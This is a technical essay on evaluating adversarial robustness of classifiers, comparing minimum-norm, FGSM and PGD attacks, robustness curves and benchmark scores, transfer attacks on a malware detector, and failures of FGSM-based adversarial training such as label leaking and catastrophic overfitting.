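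The attack then moves δ a distance α against the gradient, projects the result to within the new $\varepsilon_k$ and clips it to the valid range. Both α and γ shrink during the run, so the budget varies widely around the boundary at first and then settles. Under ℓ∞, Pintor and colleagues start with α between 10 and 1,000. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the early steps overshoot and the projection leaves most features at the edge of the budget, much as a sign step would.

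In a one-feature model where the correct class's lead is $0.5 - 10\delta - 100\delta^2$, the nearest error is just beyond δ = 0.0366. The linear estimate gives a first budget of 0.5/10 = 0.05, where the model errs. With γ = 0.3, the next budget is 0.035, where the model is right again, so the attack raises the budget to 0.0455 and finds an error at a smaller distance than the first. The following budgets are 0.0319 (no error), 0.0414 (error), 0.0290 (no error) and 0.0377 (error). After six adjustments, the best distance is within 3% of the true one, and smaller values of γ later close the remaining gap.

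The attack converges quickly on real networks too. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, it needed between 14 and 22 queries to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. Pintor and colleagues also compared it with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks at ε = 0.0004, about a tenth of one colour level. The attack fooled one network on 55.2% of images, while PGD fooled it on 51.0%. On the other network, both attacks succeeded on 49.0% of images.

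### From five distances to a curve

Suppose a minimum-norm attack returns distances of 0, 3, 7, 12 and 20 for five images, in units of 1/255. The distance of 0 means the model misclassifies the clean image. When an attack finds no error for an image, Pintor and colleagues set the distance to infinity.

Robust accuracy is then 80% below 3/255, 60% from 3/255 to 7/255, 40% from 7/255 to 12/255, 20% from 12/255 to 20/255, and zero above that. The tester can read off the accuracy at any budget, such as 40% at 8/255, without running the attack again.

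A second model could have distances of 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Like the first, it would have 80% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy at 8/255, so a leaderboard that fixes ε at 8/255 would rank the two as equal. At 10/255, however, the second model's accuracy would be 0%, while the first model's would still be 40%.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Carlini and colleagues suggest the median or mean distance. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so it doesn't depend on how far away the more resistant images are. If the most resistant image for the first model were at 200/255 instead of 20/255, the median would still be 7/255.

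The area under the curve uses all the distances. An image with distance $d_i$ adds to the curve's height at every ε below $d_i$ and nowhere else, so

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_i,\ \varepsilon_0).$$

The area up to $\varepsilon_0$ is therefore the mean distance after capping every distance at $\varepsilon_0$. Dividing this area by $\varepsilon_0$ gives a normalised area, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to $\varepsilon_0$.

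| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 40% | 40% |
| Median distance | 7/255 | 8/255 |
| Normalised area up to 8/255 | 65% | 75% |
| Normalised area up to 20/255 | 42% | 33% |

The second model leads if the tester stops at 8/255, and the first leads if the tester continues to 20/255. The ranking switches at 11.5/255. So a tester who uses the area still has to choose a largest ε. The area also gives every budget up to that limit the same weight, even though a developer may care much more about some budgets than others.

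Extending the integral until accuracy reaches zero doesn't solve this, because the single most resistant image then sets the upper limit. If the perturbation needed to fool the first model on that image rose from 20/255 to 40/255, the model would be more robust, but its normalised area would fall from 42% to 31%.

### Scoring attacks with AttackBench

AttackBench uses areas to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. The raw area also depends on the model's clean accuracy, so, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out, it does not allow a fair comparison across models. AttackBench corrects for this by comparing each attack with the best result that any attack has achieved. For each image it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found, and these distances give a best known curve $\rho_*$.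 In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, the area under the robustness evaluation curve (AUREC) and the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) are

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{AOI}_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{AUREC}_*},$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. AttackBench itself uses the names AUSEC and local optimality, and it averages the index over several models to rank attacks. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

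Suppose the best known distances for the first model are 0, 3, 7, 12 and 20, and a weaker attack finds 0, 3, 9 and 18 but fails on the last image. The best area is 8.4, the weaker attack's area is 10, and clean accuracy times $\varepsilon_0$ is 16. The weaker attack's index is therefore (16 − 10)/(16 − 8.4), or 79%. The index also depends on the choice of range. If the last image's best known distance were 40 and the attack still failed on it, the index would be 92%.

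Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations, each with at most 2,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average score, 97.6%, and FGSM scored 62.9%. For 2.4% of images, FGSM failed at every budget it tried. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

They also found large differences between versions of the same attack. Under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a widely used library. The library's default of five restarts used up the queries before the search could reach small budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss.

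### What a curve reveals about a faulty test

At some perturbation budgets, we know roughly how accurate a model can be. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at a budget of 0.2. If measured accuracy is still high at such budgets, the attack has failed.

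An accuracy curve that falls too slowly is an earlier warning. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) defend ImageNet classifiers by passing each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, without changing the classifier itself. They tested the defence on ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, first against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filters, and then against an adaptive attacker who knew about the filters and averaged the gradient over several random draws at each PGD step.

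| Budget ε | Attacker unaware of the filters | Adaptive, 5 draws | Adaptive, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | 81.96% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | – | – |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | – | – |

Against the unaware attacker, a tenfold increase in the budget lowers accuracy by only 17.5 points. This small drop suggests that the attack is hardly working, but a tester who saw only the 74.66% at 4/255 could mistake it for a good result. Guesmi and Shafique call these figures an upper bound and refer readers to their adaptive tests. The adaptive attacker with 20 draws lowers accuracy by about 15 points more than the unaware attacker at 2/255 and 50 points more at 8/255, so a tester who compared the two attacks only at 2/255 would greatly underestimate the gap at the larger budget.

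The adaptive figures are upper bounds as well. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy at 8/255 by another 6.3 points, and more draws would probably lower it further. The main results for this model used only five draws per step, with accuracy of 56.74% under adaptive PGD at 4/255 and 64.17% under a variant that ignores the filters when computing gradients. With 20 draws the figure is 38.57%.

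In the five-draw column, the reported accuracy under attack at 1/255 is 81.96%, higher than the clean accuracy of 80.48%. This can't happen if the tester uses the same images and counts every clean error as an error under attack. The two tests may have used different images, or some perturbations may have corrected a wrong answer. The difference is small, but a reader who saw only the result at 4/255 would have had no reason to question how the tests were run.

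An accuracy curve that falls to zero doesn't prove that an attack is good, because a weak attack can also reach zero at a larger budget. FGSM fools models on nearly all images if ε is large enough, yet it has one of the lowest scores in AttackBench.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious drawback of testing at many budgets is the extra computation. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports about 115 and 177 hours for evaluating two recent models on a single V100 graphics processor. Repeating that in full at ten budgets would take 48 and 74 days. Skipping images on which the attack has already succeeded would reduce this considerably, and minimum-norm attacks reduce it much more. Scionis and colleagues estimate whole curves with 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 at one budget.

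Curves from minimum-norm attacks take less computation, but they may be looser upper bounds because these attacks are not the strongest available under ℓ∞. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 results, the best minimum-norm attack scored 90.8%, well below the 97.6% scored by targeted Auto-PGD with a binary search. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is only comparable to others under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They report a median distance of 0.032 for a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. This is slightly more than 8/255, so at least half of their 1,000 test images withstood the attack at 8/255. The best known accuracy for that network at the time was 44.0%. The choice of images may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

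There is also no agreed way to reduce a curve to a single number for a leaderboard or an abstract. The median, the mean and the area can each put a different model first, and *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* proposes another measure, the adversarial hypervolume. This is a disadvantage for anyone who has to rank a hundred defences, but it matters much less to a developer who wants to know where a particular model fails.

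The objection about loose bounds is the more serious one, because a complete curve from a weak attack can be more misleading than a single careful measurement. Testers can check for this by running a strong fixed-budget attack, such as AutoAttack, at a few budgets and measuring how far the curve lies above those points. At least one of these budgets should be large, because PGD missed the most adversarial examples at large budgets in the exact tests by Tjeng and colleagues.

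## The case for one-step attacks

AutoAttack can need several thousand passes through a model for each image at one budget. FGSM needs only one gradient per image for all budgets, because it always computes the gradient at the clean image. A tester can compute the gradient's signs once, scale them by 1/255, 2/255 and so on, and measure the model's accuracy under FGSM at twenty budgets with one gradient and twenty ordinary predictions per image. If the results were close to PGD's, testers would not have to choose between testing one budget carefully and testing many.

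The saving matters even more in adversarial training, which attacks every training image in each pass through the data. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with adversarially trained image classifiers and trained them further on new datasets. Each update needs eight gradients with seven-step PGD (seven for the attack and one for the weights) but only two with FGSM. Training with FGSM should therefore be about four times faster, and on average it was. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, a Swin transformer (a type of image classifier) took 776 minutes to train with PGD and 192 with FGSM.

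Across five datasets, the FGSM-trained Swin models were only 0.39 points less accurate under ten-step PGD at 4/255, and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255. This is good evidence that FGSM is useful for training, at least when the starting model is already robust. Training from scratch with FGSM risks catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi measured all these accuracies with iterative attacks, so the results are not evidence that FGSM works as a test.

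### Where one step is enough

One FGSM step finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear two-class model, so it should come close for a model that is nearly linear across the threat set. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* compares FGSM with PGD on models that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker may change six numeric features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each. PGD took ten steps of 2ε/10 from one random start. The models were a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, both with ordinary training. The table shows the share of correct predictions that each attack turned into errors, averaged over three training runs.

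| Budget ε | Logistic regression, FGSM | Logistic regression, PGD | Neural network, FGSM | Neural network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.68% | 3.68% | 5.25% | 5.26% |
| 0.2 | 8.56% | 8.56% | 11.61% | 11.63% |
| 0.3 | 14.33% | 14.33% | 18.58% | 18.64% |

The two attacks agree on logistic regression, as expected mathematically. On the neural network, the largest gap between them is about five people in a test set of 9,045, so ten times the computation made almost no difference. According to the paper, close agreement does not prove either attack optimal, since both could miss the same errors. I expect few such misses with a network and perturbations this small.

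 The gap does grow with ε, from 0.01 to 0.06 points.

In deep image classifiers it grows much further. Zhao and Bagchi compared the perturbations that FGSM and seven-step PGD produced for the same Caltech256 images, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\delta_F, \delta_P) = \frac{\delta_F \cdot \delta_P}{\|\delta_F\|_2\,\|\delta_P\|_2}.$$

If both attacks move every feature by the full ε but choose opposite signs for a share $q$ of the features, the cosine similarity between their perturbations is $1 - 2q$. A similarity of 0.8 would mean that they disagree on one feature in ten. Zhao and Bagchi found that the similarity fell as ε rose. FGSM also became weaker relative to PGD, both in the loss it reached and in the errors it caused. They used a different model for each ε, trained for that ε, so some of the change may come from the models.

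On the one-feature model where FGSM overshot, FGSM and a long run of small PGD steps also end at the same point for any budget up to 0.04, the perturbation size at which the score is lowest. They end at different points for larger budgets.

The same pattern appears when each attack supplies the training images. Here Zhao and Bagchi trained only the Swin transformer's final layer, then measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training budget:

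| Budget ε | Trained on PGD | Trained on FGSM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.17% | 80.17% | 0.00 |
| 4/255 | 71.41% | 71.30% | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 53.43% | 52.30% | 1.13 |
| 16/255 | 31.07% | 27.23% | 3.84 |
| 24/255 | 17.84% | 11.94% | 5.90 |
| 32/255 | 10.88% | 5.01% | 5.87 |

None of these runs collapsed during training, so Zhao and Bagchi attribute the difference to FGSM being the weaker attack. One-step attacks therefore lose accuracy at large budgets, where a way to extend the robustness curve with little compute would be most useful.

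### Attacking a model through a substitute

The attacks described so far require the target's gradients. An attacker who can't compute them may use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model on similar data, or on the target's own outputs, and attacking that instead. Altered inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target too, because models that learn the same task tend to make related mistakes. Transfer attacks are also a common way to use gradient attacks on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful gradient.

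The claim that one-step attacks transfer better goes back to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained four versions of Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and attacked 1,000 images on each one at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. They then showed the altered images to the other three. Besides FGSM and the basic iterative method, they tried an iterative attack that moves towards the class the model considers least likely. These are averages over their results:

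| Attack | Error rate on the attacked model | Transfer rate to other models | Error rate on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

The more often an attack fooled the model it was built on, the less often its successful examples also fooled other models. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against a model the attacker cannot inspect.

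The transfer rate exaggerates the difference, however. It counts only images on which the attack fooled the first model, so a stronger attack has a larger denominator. Suppose FGSM fools the first model on 60 images and the second on 30 of those, while an iterative attack fools the first on 80 and the second on the same 30. The transfer rates are 50% and 37.5%, although both attacks fooled the second model equally often. In the last column, which avoids this problem, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks from 15 points to 5 but is still real. When Kurakin and colleagues counted an error only if the right label was missing from the model's five best guesses, FGSM averaged 26% on the other models and the basic iterative method 17%.

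Transfer also depends strongly on the perturbation budget, ε. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased successes on the first model by less than 1% but increased successful transfers by more than 20%, so a budget large enough for a direct attack can be too small for a transfer attack.

### Do iterative attacks overfit the substitute?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks might overfit by exploiting details of one network's weights that other networks don't share, but said they hadn't studied this further. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) develops the idea, arguing that one step "underfits" the model because the loss isn't linear over large distances, while many steps overfit it. As a remedy, it describes a form of the momentum that Auto-PGD also uses.

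Adding momentum improves the transfer of iterative attacks enough to undermine the argument for FGSM. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a substitute network, ResNet-50, at a perturbation size of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on 12 other targets. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the basic iterative method on 99.6%, yet FGSM did better on all 12 other targets, with an average of 28.7% against 21.7%. Adding momentum to the iterative method, still with ten steps, raised its average to 33.1%, and it beat FGSM on 11 of the 12. GRA, another iterative attack in the benchmark, averaged 65.4% on the other targets and still fooled the ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images, so an attack that is very strong on the substitute can also transfer well.

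Even without momentum, overfitting may not be the main reason for the poor transfer. Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to the 16/255 budget, so a feature reaches that limit only if its gradient never changes sign. If one of the ten steps goes the other way, the feature ends at 12.8/255, while FGSM always moves it the full 16/255.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) tested this by varying the step size and the number of steps separately. With the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer, and with enough of them the basic iterative method overtook FGSM. If overfitting were the main cause, more steps should have made transfer worse. The paper also found that transfer closely followed the perturbation's ℓ2 length. Length can't explain everything, because FGSM already produces the longest perturbation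 an ℓ∞ budget allows, so no iterative attack could overtake it if length alone determined transfer.

Other results are mixed. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also reports that many attacks without momentum transfer better with more steps. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that transfer declined as the steps increased on models that combine sound and video. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, on six commercial models that handle images and text, success at forcing a chosen output rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 84.5% at 500.

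Overfitting probably happens in some settings, but a comparison at ten steps can't show that it does. *SoK* (2023), a review of such evaluations, calls the usual ten steps arbitrary and recommends running attacks until their success rate plateaus. It also notes that a real attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance.

### FGSM and PGD against a malware detector

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent argument for one-step testing in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*. Their target was a random forest of 200 trees that uses 30 numeric features to classify Windows program files as harmless or malicious. It was right on 88.2% of 1,195 test files. They trained a small neural network on the forest's answers to serve as a substitute, and it was right on 74.0%. They attacked the substitute with FGSM and with ten PGD steps of ε/4, then gave the altered features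 to the forest.

In the table, success is the share of files that the forest misclassified, and relative length is the ℓ2 length of PGD's perturbations divided by that of FGSM's. The last two columns are explained below.

| Budget ε | FGSM success | PGD success | Relative length | Implied FGSM success on substitute | Implied PGD success on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.842 | 65.9% | 66.1% |
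| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% | 0.815 | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 0.801 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.793 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 0.788 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.782 | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.775 | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.770 | 65.9% | 65.9% |

FGSM did better at every budget. The paper's abstract compares the two attacks' best results, 52.9% for FGSM and 45.2% for the other, which came at different budgets. At ε = 0.15 the gap is larger, 52.9% against 43.7%.

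Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits the substitute. If so, PGD should fool the substitute more often than FGSM does, and the forest less often. The paper doesn't list success on the substitute, but it does give a transfer score, defined as success on the target divided by success on the substitute. The last two columns show success on the target divided by this score, which should equal success on the substitute.

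The implied success rate on the substitute is about 66% for both attacks at all eight budgets. If so, a twentyfold increase in ε made no difference on the substitute, and PGD had no advantage on the model it was attacking. But a plot in the paper shows success on the substitute rising with ε, so the plot and the constant rate can't both be right. Perhaps the calculation divided every row by the same number. In that case, the transfer score is only the target's success rate rescaled, and it provides no evidence of overfitting.

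Perturbation length is another possible explanation for part of the gap. PGD's perturbations were 21% shorter on average according to the paper, or 20% going by its eight rows. At ε = 0.15, they were about as long as FGSM's would be at 0.15 × 0.775 ≈ 0.116. Interpolating between the FGSM results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives a success rate of about 47.8% there, which reduces the gap from 9.2 points to about 4. The same calculation leaves gaps of 1 to 3.5 points at budgets from 0.02 to 0.10. It doesn't narrow the gap at 0.20, because FGSM had stopped improving by then. Length thus seems to account for a good part of the difference, and overfitting could still explain some of the rest.

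The success rates also seem to include files that the forest misclassified before any attack. At ε = 0.15, the forest's accuracy was 47.1% under FGSM and 56.3% under PGD, and each accuracy and its corresponding success rate add up to 100%. About 11.8 points of every success rate may therefore be ordinary error. Subtracting it leaves the gap in points unchanged but increases FGSM's relative advantage. At ε = 0.01, FGSM would have added about 7.1 points of error and PGD about 4.2.

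The reported significance tests (p < 0.002) treat the eight budgets as separate observations, although all eight use the same files and the same two models. With 1,195 files, a gap of 9.2 points is still too large to be due to chance in the choice of test files. The study can't show whether the result would hold for another substitute, since it trained only one. Its resilience index, where a higher value should mean a more robust model, is also inconsistent. The paper's formula gives about 47 under FGSM and 55 under PGD, but the paper reports 54.99 and 49.76, which reverses the order.

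Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the features without building working programs from them, so some of the altered inputs may not correspond to any possible file. They recommend FGSM as the preferred method for large-scale testing of hidden detectors. The data support including FGSM in such tests, but they don't justify leaving out iterative attacks, especially since the study didn't try any with momentum.

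### What transfer says about the worst case

A transferred input that stays within the budget and fools the target counts as an error, just as one from a direct attack does. The malware result therefore shows that the forest's robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 is at most 47.1% under the feature changes Alevcan and colleagues allowed. PGD gave a looser bound of 56.3%, so FGSM provided better evidence in this case.

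Neither figure shows how far below 47.1% the true value lies. Both attacks increased the substitute's loss, but the forest may correctly classify a point where that loss is high, and its worst errors may occur at points that the substitute's loss does not reveal. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how little a substitute's results can predict. At ε = 0.01, FGSM left the paper's neural network with 95.5% accuracy, but the examples made on that network reduced a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%.

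Resistance to transferred examples is even weaker evidence of robustness. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* describes a small neural network trained on clean records and on PGD examples made in advance for a different model. Under a direct PGD attack at ε = 0.3, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 4.45%, compared with 74.20% for a network trained on fresh attacks against itself.

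For the same reason, FGSM's lead in a transfer test doesn't make it the stronger attack when the tester can use the model's gradients. A developer who expects attackers to lack access to the gradients has good reason to run transfer tests, but those attackers can still use momentum or any other iterative method. Ten-step PGD requires ten gradient computations and FGSM adds only one more, so there is little reason not to run both.

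## Defences that withstand FGSM and fail against PGD

Unlike the malware detector in the transfer tests, many image classifiers are trained on FGSM examples to save computation. A one-step test of such a classifier repeats the attack used in training, so a high score is almost no evidence of robustness. One network described below classified 86.7% of FGSM images correctly but misclassified every image under PGD at the same ε.

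### A slope that points the wrong way

With the rescaled logits discussed earlier, the attack had no gradient to follow. Gradient masking can also leave a perfectly usable gradient that leads away from the errors. Suppose the correct class's score, as a function of the change δ to a single feature, is

$$s(\delta) = 0.5 - 2\delta + 1200\,\delta^3,$$

and the model errs when $s$ is negative. The budget is ε = 0.1. At δ = 0 the score falls slightly to the right, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, where the score is 1.5. All the errors are on the left, below about δ = −0.082. In the earlier overshooting example a shorter step would have found an error, but here every step from the clean input goes the wrong way.

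An iterative attack that starts at the clean input does no better. With steps of 0.01, it moves right and then alternates between 0.02 and 0.03, where the score stays near 0.47. PGD succeeds if its random start lands to the left of −0.024, which happens about 38% of the time. Ten restarts raise the chance of at least one success to about 99%.

This model's only protection is a small bump in the loss around the clean input. Training on FGSM examples can produce such bumps, because a bump that misdirects the attack lowers the training loss just as real robustness does.

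### Label leaking

The first clear sign of a problem with FGSM training was that a model classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception network on ImageNet with FGSM and measured 76.6% accuracy on clean images, 86.2% on FGSM images at ε = 2, and 88.7% at ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale).

In label leaking, a model learns to recognise the correct label from the FGSM perturbation. It can do this because FGSM computes its gradient from that label and takes a single, predictable step. For example, a pixel might be mid-grey, 0.5, in every clean image. If the loss at 0.5 rises with the pixel's value for cats and falls with it for dogs, FGSM changes the pixel to 0.5 + ε in cat pictures and 0.5 − ε in dog pictures. The model can then tell cats from dogs by that pixel alone. For this to work, as the pixel's value increases from 0.5, the loss on a cat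 picture has to rise and then fall again before the value reaches 0.5 + ε.

Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating models with FGSM on true labels and recommended one-step attacks that don't use the label. One of these is a single-step version of their least-likely-class attack. A network trained on it showed no leaking, but it had hardly any resistance to iterative attacks. These are accuracies at ε = 16:

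| Training | One step, least likely class | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | 73.9% | 23.2% | 1.5% |

Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Testing with another one-step attack would not have revealed this weakness, because training on any of the one-step attacks studied gave resistance to all the others.

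### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure. A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples by having a low loss everywhere in the threat set, which is what the developer wants. It can also satisfy

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y),$$

which means that the one-step attack finds a harmless point while harmful ones exist elsewhere. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum. One-step training doesn't distinguish between the two.

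They found several signs of the second solution in the Inception network trained on the least-likely-class attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not simply flat.

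The most informative test added a small random step before the gradient computation. The attack moves each feature up or down by ε/2 at random, then uses the other ε/2 for a normal one-step attack, so it still needs only one gradient. It raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step caused fewer errors, 58.3%, so a random first step worked better against this network than a step based on the gradient at the clean image.

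Examples made on a different, undefended network also fooled the trained network more often (36.3%) than examples made on the trained network itself (26.6%). Tramèr and colleagues therefore advised testing defences with transfer attacks as well as direct ones.

A better one-step attack solves the problem only until a model is trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from FGSM with the random step. The network classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

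### Catastrophic overfitting

Later researchers found that one-step training often works at first and then fails suddenly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. For about the first 22 passes through the data, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack on this network as PGD, which produced an average loss at most 5% higher. The network then lost its robustness to PGD within a single pass.

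The table shows this run and a later one from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The later run used a ResNet-18 and FGSM-RS, a version of FGSM with a random start. For that run, "before" means the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy and "after" means the final network.

| Training | Moment | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
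|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | Before | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | After | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS, 16/255 | Before | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| FGSM-RS, 16/255 | After | 76.62% | 0.00% |

In the second run, clean accuracy also rose, from 54.69% to 80.80%. A developer who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training had suddenly gone very well.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss surface changes during training. Early on, it is nearly linear between the clean image and the FGSM image. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around both images, and points in the region between them get closer to being misclassified but are still classified correctly. Finally, that region crosses the boundary. FGSM's single step jumps over it, so FGSM misses the errors that PGD finds by stopping inside.

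The process is easy to follow with one feature and a budget of 0.1. The last formula is the overshooting example from the start.

| Stage | Correct class's score | Score at the FGSM point, δ = 0.1 | Lowest score from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 − 3δ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shortly before the collapse | 0.5 − 15δ + 150δ² | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| After the collapse | 0.5 − 40δ + 500δ² | 1.50 | −0.30 |

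FGSM training measures only the score at δ = 0.1, which improves at every stage while the lowest score gets worse. The training loss does not penalise this change, because no training example lies between the clean image and δ = 0.1. After the collapse, many FGSM images have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, and training on them tends to distort the loss surface further.

A collapsed model has adapted to one particular step length. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at other budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, an effect they call epsilon overfitting. An FGSM test at the training budget therefore gives the most misleading result. A sweep over smaller budgets can expose the problem by showing that accuracy rises as the budget grows, which Carlini and colleagues warn about.

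### Gradient alignment and the size of the budget

FGSM is exact if the gradient is the same everywhere in the threat set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how far a model is from that condition with gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where each feature of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and the average runs over images and random points. It equals 1 for a model that is linear across the threat set. It is near 0 if the gradient at the clean image says nothing about the gradient elsewhere. In a model with two features, gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6 and the same signs, so FGSM would take the same step from either point. Gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0, and FGSM would move the first feature in opposite directions. In the CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell steeply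 at the moment of collapse.

The measure also helps explain why larger training budgets are more dangerous. For an FGSM step with signs $p$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + \varepsilon p) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, p^\top H p,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Doubling ε doubles the part that FGSM takes into account and quadruples the part that it ignores. A bend that hardly matters at 4/255 can therefore hide an error at 8/255.

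These defences fail abruptly as ε grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM, each tested at the ε used in its training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.72% at 2/255, 61.58% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The paper also lists two ImageNet classifiers with almost identical clean accuracy (48.50% and 48.55%), whose accuracy under PGD was 25.86% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

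The same collapse can also happen in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters.

### Random starts, larger noise and alignment penalties

FGSM-RS begins at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball, takes one step of 1.25ε and projects the result back. Its inventors thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but then setting the perturbation of every feature to +ε or −ε, which removes the variety inside the ball. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety of that kind was unnecessary.

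They propose that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a step size α, the root-mean-square length is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At α = 1.25ε, this length is about 0.89 times that of an FGSM perturbation. At ε = 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255 gives the same length. They trained networks with this smaller step and no randomness, and stopped before any collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, against 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. This result strongly supports their explanation.

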